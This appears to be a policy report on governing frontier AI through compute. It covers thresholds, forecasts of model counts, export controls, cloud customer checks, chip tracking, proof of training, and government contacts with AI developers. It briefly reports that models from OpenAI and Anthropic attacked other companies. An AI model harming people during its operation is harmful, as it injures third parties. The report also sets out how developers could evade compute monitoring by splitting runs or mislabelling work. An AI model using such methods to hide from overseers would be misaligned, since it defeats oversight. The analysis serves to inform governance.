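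A third argument is that researchers still disagree about which properties make a model dangerous, so a law can't yet use them as its trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation should help the government learn about the risks in the meantime, and that some of these risks have little to do with any one model. For example, an insider might steal a company's unpublished research or sabotage the systems that monitor its AI.

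Supporters of compute thresholds stress that they are practical. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that training compute correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type, and is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. A high threshold automatically exempts small developers and fits with rules on computing hardware. This fit matters to anyone who counts chips, because a chip count can be used to spot an implausible FLOP figure but not to check whether a company has classified its research spending correctly.

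Entity tests also have measurement problems. If "spending on compute" includes chips that a company buys to rent out, the test covers suppliers such as Oracle and CoreWeave. If it includes only compute for the company's own models, officials have to separate that from the rest of the compute at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and Epoch AI could only guess at the split for Google. Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that the number of covered companies would stay small, but they underestimate how hard it would be to measure the large cloud companies' spending.

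The state laws adopt only part of the proposal. A developer must pass the compute test before its revenue matters, and the Illinois text requires it to apply its safety framework only to its "frontier models". A company could therefore qualify as a large frontier developer because of one huge model and have no duty to apply its framework to a smaller, more capable one.

A federal body could go further towards an entity test. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, similar to the bodies that oversee US stockbrokers. Its rules would bind all frontier developers, so it would still need a definition of a frontier developer. No federal statute currently sets a test. The advocacy group ARI complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has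 not specified.

### Closeness to the leading models

Regulators could also compare what models can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly defines frontier models as those that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. To apply either definition, a regulator would record the best scores of a year ago and cover any model that beats them.

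A test based on a model's scores needs no estimate of compute, so it would cover a model like o1-mini if its scores were high enough. It would also cover a developer that got good results from few chips, or one whose chips nobody had found. However, it works only after someone has tested the model, whereas a chip count can identify a possible developer months earlier.

The test has other weaknesses, which Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. If progress slowed, last year's best score would be close to today's, and very few models would beat it. A model trained on specialised data might be dangerous in one field and score poorly on general benchmarks, so they suggest that a law could have several tests and apply if any one of them is met. They also accept that rules based on compute, revenue or spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why legislators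 choose them.

They want to decide which developers independent auditors should examine, and there aren't many auditors. They estimate that specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. A broad test would create more demand than these organisations could meet, and might encourage auditors to produce many poor audits. They therefore propose a basic level of assurance for all frontier developers and more thorough audits of those closest to the lead.

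### How many models the thresholds would cover

The two main forecasts of how many models will pass a fixed threshold were both published in spring 2025. Kumar and Manning start with the total compute available for AI. They estimate that it grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of the historical rate of 6.3-fold and a published forecast of 3.4-fold, with the forecast given three times the weight. They assume that 40 per cent of the total goes on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divide that compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest typically used about 90 per cent of training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

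Epoch AI first projects the size of the largest training run from how much the biggest developer will invest, how much computing power the money will buy and how long the run will last. The projected size grows 4.6-fold a year, which implies a $200 billion cluster by 2030. Epoch AI then assumes that the number of notable new models grows 18 per cent a year and that their sizes follow the historical pattern. It counts versions of a model that share one large training run as a single model.

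| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10^26 FLOP (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10^26 FLOP (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | About 10 |
| End of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | About 30 (10–80) |
| End of 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | – |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| Start of 2030 | – | – | Over 200 (61–528) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 per cent intervals, while Epoch AI's ranges run from a scenario in which investment stalls to one in which it booms. The forecasts agree closely for the end of 2026, but both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Kumar and Manning also checked their method by "predicting" 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside their intervals. They had fitted the method to data from those same years, so the check shows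 that it describes the past but is weaker evidence that it can predict the future.

The forecast for a threshold that moves with the largest training run, 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of that run, also needs caution. Much of its steadiness comes from the method's assumption that the way compute is divided among models, relative to the largest one, doesn't change. Under that assumption, when total compute grows, the largest run grows with it and the number of models near the top stays about the same. The observed counts from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, and the forecast for 2028 has an interval of 7 to 35. A relative threshold should still give a steadier count than a fixed one, but a regulator that hired staff for exactly 15 models a year could have twice as many to oversee.

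The public count can test the forecasts only up to 2025. Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. It had counted 24 at the end of 2024, so at the same pace the total would have been about 42 by the end of 2025, close to the forecast of 45.

The 10^26 line is harder to check. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above it in the mid-2025 list, and Epoch AI later added Grok 4. The hardware evidence suggests that GPT-4.5 is above it too. That makes three or four models, which is at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025 and well below Epoch AI's ten. Developers may have trained more without disclosing enough to show it, or may have chosen smaller runs, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5. In July 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring remarked in passing that "only a handful" of models exceeded 10^26, but this doesn't settle whether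 the forecasts of 24 and 30 for the end of 2026 are too high.

### Why there are more models than companies

The 33 models in Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers. OpenAI made eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five, which together is more than half. A developer that passes the threshold once tends to pass it again, which adds to the number of models but not the number of developers.

Chip supply makes the difference larger. At the end of 2025, a quarter of the chips used by the five leading US developers came to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is enough for 41 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP, or about 165 a year if each takes 90 days. In principle, those five companies could produce every model in the forecast for 2028 within a year.

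More companies will probably train models above 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning assume that more developers will train models near the largest size, and falling costs will make 10^25 FLOP affordable for many more firms. But a forecast of 165 models is no reason to expect 165 companies, or even the 60 implied by the mid-2025 ratio of models to developers.

The EU procedure requires a notification for each model, so the Commission's workload grows with the number of models. Under the state laws, one safety framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, so the number of frameworks grows only with the number of companies. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could either lighten the duties for less risky models while hiring more staff, or narrow the rules to cover fewer models.

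### Treaty proposals converted into chips

Several proposed international agreements would set far lower thresholds than any law in force. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds in four of them. Groups led by Aaron Scher, Andrea Miotti and Ananthi Al Ramiah wrote three, and Anthony Aguirre wrote the fourth. The table converts thresholds in FLOP/s into numbers of H100s at peak speed, and uses the worked example's assumptions to convert thresholds in FLOP into minimum cluster sizes.

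| Proposal | Computing speed: regulated from | Computing speed: banned above | Training run: regulated from | Training run: banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 16 H100s | – | 10^22 FLOP (4 H100s) | 10^24 FLOP (370 H100s) |
| Miotti | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP (3,700 H100s) | 10^27 FLOP (367,000 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP (3,700 H100s) | 10^27 FLOP (367,000 H100s) |
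| Al Ramiah | – | – | – | 10^25 FLOP (3,700 H100s) |

Being regulated means being monitored under Scher's proposal and needing a licence under Miotti's and Aguirre's. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and would have cost about $540,000 at the 2022 price. They could complete a training run of 10^22 FLOP in three weeks.

Scher's and Al Ramiah's bans would have prohibited GPT-4. Miotti's and Aguirre's would have allowed Grok 4's training run with a licence, since it used half their limit on total computation. But the five largest data centres of November 2026 are all far above both their limits on computing speed.

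Miotti's limits on speed and on training are also much less closely matched than Aguirre's. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about nine years to complete a 10^27 FLOP run, so in practice the speed limit would stop such a run long before the training limit did. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete it in about eleven months, so either of Aguirre's limits could be the one that matters.

An agreement with a threshold this low would have to rely on tracking new chips from the factory, because satellite images would not pick out sites of 100 chips and inspectors could not search every building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres drawing more than 0.1 MW, roughly what 100 H100s need, compared with 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW. Those figures cover data centres of every kind, so the number with AI chips is smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten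 think the concentrated supply chain makes tracking feasible, but tracking new chips would not find undeclared ones that owners already had.

### Applying the tests to the candidate actors

The table applies the tests to the eleven organisations on the candidate-actor list. It relies on public estimates, so "not covered" often means only that nobody has published evidence of a large enough model. The spending test uses an illustrative threshold of $1 billion a year on compute for a company's own models. The results of the test for closeness to the leaders are judgements, because no regulator has published a list based on that test.

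Some tests also cover organisations that are not on the list. The EU threshold covers Mistral, Nvidia, ByteDance and Z.ai if they offer their largest models in Europe, and the cluster test covers Oracle because it owns Abilene.

| Test | Covered | Uncertain | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model above 10^25 FLOP (EU) | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | Huawei, if it offers its largest model in the EU | Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla, Reflection AI, US government |
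| Model above 10^26 FLOP (three US states) | SpaceXAI, probably OpenAI and Anthropic | Google DeepMind and Meta, which have enough chips but no published estimate above the line | Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla, Huawei and Reflection AI until they train one; US government by definition |
| Model above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million (heavier state duties) | SpaceXAI, probably OpenAI and Anthropic | Google DeepMind and Meta | As above; Reflection AI would also need the revenue |
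| Cluster above 10^20 FLOP/s (revoked US order) | Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Amazon | Tesla, if its 120,000 H100e are at one site | OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent; Huawei's Horinger site, Reflection AI, US government |
| $1 billion a year on compute for own models (illustrative) | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI, Reflection AI | Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla, Huawei | US government, if the test covers only companies |
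| Within 12 months of the leading models | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, Reflection AI | Tesla and US government, with no known general-purpose model to test |
| Treaty proposals regulating from 16 to 1,000 H100s | All eleven | – | – |

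## Getting information from chip sellers and cloud companies

Public estimates of who has AI chips have wide ranges, and the frontier AI laws rely on developers to report their own training compute. Other companies, such as chip sellers and cloud companies, already have exact figures for much of what analysts must estimate. The table shows what each kind of company knows and how governments could get that information in late 2026.

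| Who holds the records | What they know | What they don't know | Legal instrument, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers and server manufacturers | Buyer, model, quantity, delivery address | Later moves and resales, the final user | Export licences, in force for some destinations and buyers; monthly reports on some shipments, since November 2026 |
| Cloud companies | Tenant, chip-hours, network layout, power use | What the tenant does with other suppliers, and often what the work is for | Customer checks at data centres outside the US, since November 2026; a 2024 proposal for US cloud companies |
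| Data-centre owners | Power, cooling, construction dates | Often the chip model, and what the tenants run | Building and air permits; energy reporting in the EU; a disclosure duty announced in Malaysia |
| Developers | Everything, including the purpose of each job | – | Reports on training compute under EU and US state law, but no duty to account for all chip use |

### Sales records and export licences

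A chipmaker often sells to a server manufacturer such as Dell or Foxconn, which knows the next buyer. A government that combined both companies' records could identify the buyers of much of the 3.4 million H100-equivalents (H100e) that Epoch AI cannot assign to a large owner. Sellers know much less about what happens after delivery. For example, 50,000 chips are missing from Nvidia's record of Megaspeed's sites.

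Export licences are the main way the US government learns about buyers. An exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, and has to say who will receive the chips and what for. Even a failed application shows what a buyer wanted, which satellite images cannot. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a House of Representatives disclosure in November 2026 showed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would have made six clusters of 184,000 H100e, enough for six simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's.

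Chips sent to data centres inside the United States need no export licence, and the United States hosts most of the large clusters that analysts have found. The cluster reports required by Biden's executive order would have covered those sites, but the reporting requirement ended when Trump revoked the order.

### Rationing chips under the AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, BIS published the AI Diffusion Framework, an attempt to ration chips by country and by company. It left 18 close allies almost unrestricted, kept the near-ban on arms-embargoed countries such as China, and capped sales to the rest of the world. Most capped countries could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027. A company that wanted more could apply for approved status, which came with security and reporting conditions and allowed up to 320,000 chips over two years.

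Small orders needed no licence. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the limit as 26.9 million total processing performance (TPP) per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. TPP, the measure BIS uses for chips, is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832.

In the worked example, 50,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 67 days but would need 11 months to match Grok 4's training compute, longer than the nine months that Epoch AI considers economic. The caps would therefore have allowed many countries to host a second-tier training run while keeping the largest runs in the United States, in allied countries or with approved companies. To enforce the caps, BIS would have had to keep a running count of chips by country and company, which is close to what a regulator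 needs to list candidate actors.

BIS never built that ledger. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, after protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It formally rescinded the framework in November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rescission removed the small-order exception, the approved status for data centres and a control on exporting the parameters of AI models. Because BIS never enforced the caps, the framework provides no evidence on whether buyers would have respected them or split their orders to get round them.

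### Checking where a chip is

A location check would address the problem of chips moving after delivery. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location, and would require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

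The usual proposal for checking a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it, which rules out mainland China. A slow network can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. To fake a location, a smuggler would have to extract the key and use it on a machine near the server.

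These checks would help to find smuggled chips, but they wouldn't show who is renting a chip. A chip in the Malaysian state of Johor would pass the check even if a company in Beijing were renting it. Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations, which has the same limitation.

### Asking cloud companies who their customers are

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud companies should vet their largest customers, much as banks do. As Ansari describes the idea, a cloud company would find out who ultimately owns the customer, who its key staff are and what it wants the chips for. The company would also add up the customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

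In the worked example, a 10^26 FLOP run takes 37,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 80 million H100-hours. If the cloud company issued its first warning at a quarter of that total, it would do so on day 23, with more than two months of training left.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and colleagues, proposes a wider role for cloud companies. They could secure customers' models, keep records, verify what customers report to the government and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the law.

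In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines, which would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later. The identity checks, but not the reports on AI training, were also based on an order from Trump's first term.

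### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS has since imposed customer checks on data centres outside the United States through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This interim final rule took effect on publication, on 19 November, but BIS may still amend it after public comments close in January 2027. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that the site will give companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP of computing power. National Law Review calculates that this equals 758 H100s. That is about 2 per cent of the minimum cluster for a 10^26 FLOP run, and a cluster of that size would need 12 years to finish the run.

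The rule is meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies by making customer information a condition of sale. To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a chip seller has to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns each one. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that even when a shipment needs no licence, the seller must warn the buyer that it will need one if it later rents out that much computing power to a covered company.

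The seller keeps the customer checks and must be able to show them to BIS on request. The government automatically receives less information. It gets licence applications, including those from data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold, which must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt only if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports, which will show how many chips US companies are installing in those five countries.

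ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100e abroad in clusters large enough to train frontier models, equivalent to 6.5 clusters of 184,000 H100e each. That is close to the earlier rough figure of 1 million for offshore renting. However, both figures rely partly on ChinaTalk's modelling, and ChinaTalk calls its new numbers illustrative. ChinaTalk also finds that three sites in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, so officials could learn a lot from a few data centres.

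The rule has large gaps. It does not cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia without triggering it, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. It also exempts data centres that provide computing power only for commercial recommender systems, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. DayOne, an operator in Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, which both runs recommender systems and develops AI models. BIS would have to find out which of these the customer was using the chips for.

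Its legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services, but Congress has not passed it. A court might therefore find that BIS needed that law first. BIS maintains that, since 2023, one of its older rules has required a licence whenever a covered company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It asks companies that broke the rule to report themselves, and those that do will reveal who their past tenants were.

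### What a cloud company can infer without reading the data

Cloud companies already record the type and number of chips each customer uses, the hours of use, the network layout, the power draw and the traffic between machines, because they need this information for billing and detecting fraud. Ansari reports that Heim and colleagues consider it "highly feasible" to use it for oversight.

The number of chip-hours a customer uses limits the size of its training run. An H100 running at peak speed needs about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers, or about 14 million with 8-bit numbers. A customer that has used fewer than 28 million H100-hours therefore cannot have reached 10^26 FLOP unless it trained with 8-bit numbers. At the 35 per cent utilisation in the worked example, the run takes 80 million H100-hours. A customer that used between 28 and 80 million might have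 reached 10^26 FLOP if it used its chips unusually well, so the cloud company would have to ask how it used them.

A customer that wants 37,000 chips on one fast network is probably preparing a large training run, because a company serving a finished model can spread the work over many separate groups of chips. Once the chips are running, a training job tends to keep them busy for weeks and to produce regular bursts of traffic between servers as they exchange results. When chips are serving users, traffic in and out of the data centre rises and falls with the time of day.

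Researchers have trained programs to recognise these patterns. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy in a test across ten types of AI model. That accuracy can still produce many false alarms. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the program is right 95 per cent of the time on both training and other jobs. The program would find 95 of the training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others. The company could avoid most of these false alarms by applying the program only to its largest customers.

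Deliberate disguise is a harder problem, and Ansari found no systematic test of how well the programs handle it. A customer could add useless work or traffic to make training look like something else, though this would waste chip time. It could also split the run between cloud companies. If four companies each supplied 20 million of a run's 80 million H100-hours, each would see a customer using less than the 28 million hours that a 16-bit run needs at minimum. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, examines how developers might split or alter their workloads to avoid regulation, and concludes that cloud companies could probably detect it. Detecting a split between companies would also require them to share their records or report to one body that could add up the hours.

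Reinforcement learning is hard to classify even when nobody is hiding anything, because generating attempts at a task looks much like serving customers. A program that recognises only the older kind of training could therefore miss a growing share of a developer's work. For the largest developers, a regulator would also learn little from classifying workloads from outside. Oracle, for example, already knows that OpenAI trains models at Abilene. It is harder to find out how OpenAI divides its chips between training, research and customers, and one cloud company sees only part of that. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do much of their work on their own chips, so there may be no outside cloud company to ask.

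### Power and building records

A data centre's owner, who may not own the chips in it, knows its power capacity, its electricity use and when each building opened. Those records would remove much of the guesswork involved in estimating a site's power from satellite images, but they could not show what the chips were doing.

EU rules adopted in 2024 require data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power, enough for about 340 H100s at 1,472 W each, to report on their energy use every year. The requirement covers sites far smaller than any that satellites can identify, but operators do not have to say which chips they use. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose both their GPU imports and their power use. Officials could then compare the chips a site had imported with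 the power it drew, and notice if many of the chips were somewhere else.

### Shavit's proposal for verifying training runs

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way for inspectors to check that a developer has declared its large training runs, without having to trust the developer. While a chip is in use, it would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including its data, its settings and intermediate copies of the model.

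Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match each fingerprint to a declared run. They would then repeat short pieces of that run to confirm that the recorded data and settings lead from one saved copy of the model to the next. The developer could repeat them instead, on computers both sides trust, so its data and model never leave its control. Somebody would also have to track new chips from the factory, because inspectors can sample only the chips they know about.

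Inspectors may need to check only a small number of chips. Suppose a company has 1 million chips and secretly uses 37,000 of them for a 10^26 FLOP run, and that each of those 37,000 saves at least one fingerprint from the run. The chance that a sample of n chips misses the run is (1 − 0.037)^n, which falls below 1 per cent at about 122 chips. If the 37,000 chips were hidden among 20 million, roughly the number in the world, inspectors would need a sample of about 2,500. That is still manageable, but they would need a register of all 20 million chips to draw the sample from.

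The proposal depends on hardware features and cryptographic methods that are not ready. Ansari lists proof of training among the least mature tools for verifying a treaty. He cites estimates that such hardware mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and a further four years to deploy widely, which implies five and a half to eight years in total. Four of the eight treaty proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison still include proof of training, so those treaties would need another way to verify compliance at first.

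### Accounting for every chip-hour

A developer could account for its chips much sooner with ordinary records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log every job it runs and have an outside auditor check the totals. They want to slow AI development, and the logs would let rivals and the public confirm that a company had moved its chips away from making models more capable. The same records would show how a company divides its chips between AI development and everything else, which Epoch AI could only guess at for Google and Meta.

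Each entry in the log would give the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. Entries for research jobs would also include the code and data, and entries for customer work would include the model, the amount of text processed and whether the company later used the results for training. The company would convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, then sort the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable. It would also estimate how much of the fleet was idle, including spare machines and new racks not yet in use.

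The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's made-up example, research that improves AI capabilities takes 64 per cent of the chip-hours, serving customers 19 per cent, and idle chips 7 per cent. Other research and the programs that watch for misuse take 4 per cent each, and customer work that also feeds into training takes 2 per cent. Each report would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the "other research" category, so readers could judge whether the company had classified them honestly.

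Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would face great pressure to cheat. Two of the weaknesses that worry them most involve no outright lie. A company could have capability research done on somebody else's chips, which would not appear in its log, or label such research as safety work, since the border between the two is unclear. They argue that added measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried hard to evade the checks. This figure is an estimate for a system nobody has built. When they reposted the proposal on their blog a day later, Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail".

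If the 6 per cent error is a share of all a company's computing power, it would also grow with the company's fleet. For a fleet the size of SpaceXAI's at the end of 2025, it would be about 37,000 H100e, the minimum cluster for a 10^26 FLOP run. For OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e, it would be about 105,000. If OpenAI passed 5 million H100e during 2026, as Epoch AI expected, the error would exceed 300,000, enough to hide a run larger than Grok 4's. Accounts with that margin could show that a company had cut its research by half but could not rule out one secret frontier run.

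No law requires such accounts. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include them in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial disclosures, where a false statement carries more liability. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that verified accounts should come before nearly any limit on AI research, because a company could otherwise break the limit using chips that nobody was checking.

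### Privacy, trade secrets, cost and evasion

Counting a customer's chip-hours is much less intrusive than reading its data, but a rule with a low threshold could still cover many small customers. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from compute governance to protect privacy. The BIS threshold applies only to companies from certain countries, but a data centre has to check all its customers to find out which ones qualify. A duty meant to find frontier developers could start at 10,000 H100e, about a quarter of the minimum cluster for a 10^26 FLOP run, and exempt almost all other customers.

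Dean and Larsen's log is more intrusive because it includes transcripts of users' conversations with AI models. It leaves out the transcripts of customers whose contracts forbid the AI company from keeping their data. This protects those customers but gives the auditor less evidence for judging whether the work was really for them.

Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle for companies. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, and a legal duty to analyse its workloads would give them a reason to study a rival's research. Under the BIS rule, a chip seller may learn who a cloud company's customers are, even though the cloud company may also buy from the seller's competitors. A regulator could reduce both risks by having cloud companies send only customer names and chip-hour totals directly to the government. The government would then have to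 protect a valuable database, and Sastry and colleagues count leaks of strategic and commercial information among the main risks of compute governance.

The burden would be modest if governments used existing records. The five hyperscalers and CoreWeave own about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, so six US companies could supply most of the information. BIS expects its new rule to bring only about a hundred extra licence applications a year, according to ChinaTalk. The burden would be heavier for smaller data centres, which have to investigate who owns their customers and may lack the staff to do it.

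The BIS rule adds up the computing power of data centres that share work over a network, so a customer can't avoid the threshold by spreading a single training run over linked sites. The rule also covers intermediaries, but officials have to find out who is behind them. ChinaTalk cites Megaspeed, now under criminal investigation, as evidence that customers already evade controls this way. Customers could also avoid the checks by renting Huawei chips in China, where US regulators have no authority over the seller or the data centre. Huawei's output is still small next to Nvidia's, so only a few customers could get a minimum cluster that way. If Chinese chips became plentiful, strict checks on US chips would push the customers that regulators most want to know about towards suppliers that don't report to them.

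## Which companies governments have approached

Governments began dealing directly with frontier AI companies in 2023, three years before Epoch AI published its estimates of who uses AI chips. They have since collected voluntary promises, tested models, demanded information and opened investigations. Seven organisations have enough chips to match Grok 4's training run in 90 days: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Comparing this list with the companies governments have approached shows whether officials have focused on those with the most computing power.

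### The contacts since 2023

In May 2023 President Biden met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July those four, along with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, promised to have independent experts help test their models before release and to protect the models' parameters from theft. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists all seven. Eight more companies made similar promises that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*.

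The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, got its access to models through a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that eight companies agreed there to "deepen" access to their models before release. Four of the largest developers had agreed to testing by the institute, but three had not yet provided access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to release a model whose risks they could not control. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

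In the EU, developers of general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 first signatories. The European Commission's page for the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), listed 21 companies by September 2026, plus xAI (now SpaceXAI), which signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code restricted innovation.

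The Commission first used its power to demand information in August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026), based on an interview with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, describes two sets of requests. The Commission asked developers of "the most advanced" models how they protect those models from theft and how much access they give outside testers, and it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Companies are legally required to answer, but the Commission can fine a company for not answering only after a second request.

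Accounts of these requests differ on the date. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The 24 August date must be right, because Euractiv published its interview on 26 August. The Commission did not name the recipients at the time. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that they included Chinese companies, and cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Brussels asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their models attacked other companies.

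In the United States, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. On 4 August the White House met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss a framework for reviewing models before release, but did not publish the details. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) describes the meeting. On 29 September six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) summarises it as a promise of internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and board oversight.

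The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection, confirmed the next day that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It later subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic and reportedly plans to send demands to others, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

| Contact | Companies | From the seven with the most compute | Others |
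|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 | All except xAI | Inflection |
| White House commitments, September 2023 | 8 | None | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 | All seven | Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| EU code of practice, list of September 2026 | 22 | All except Meta; xAI signed one chapter | 16, including Aleph Alpha, Cohere, IBM, Mistral and Pleias |
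| US testing agreements, May 2026 | 3 | Google, Microsoft, xAI | None |
| EU information requests, August 2026 | More than 30 | OpenAI and Anthropic; others not public | Not public |
| FTC investigation, 2026 | Two named | OpenAI, Anthropic | Not public |
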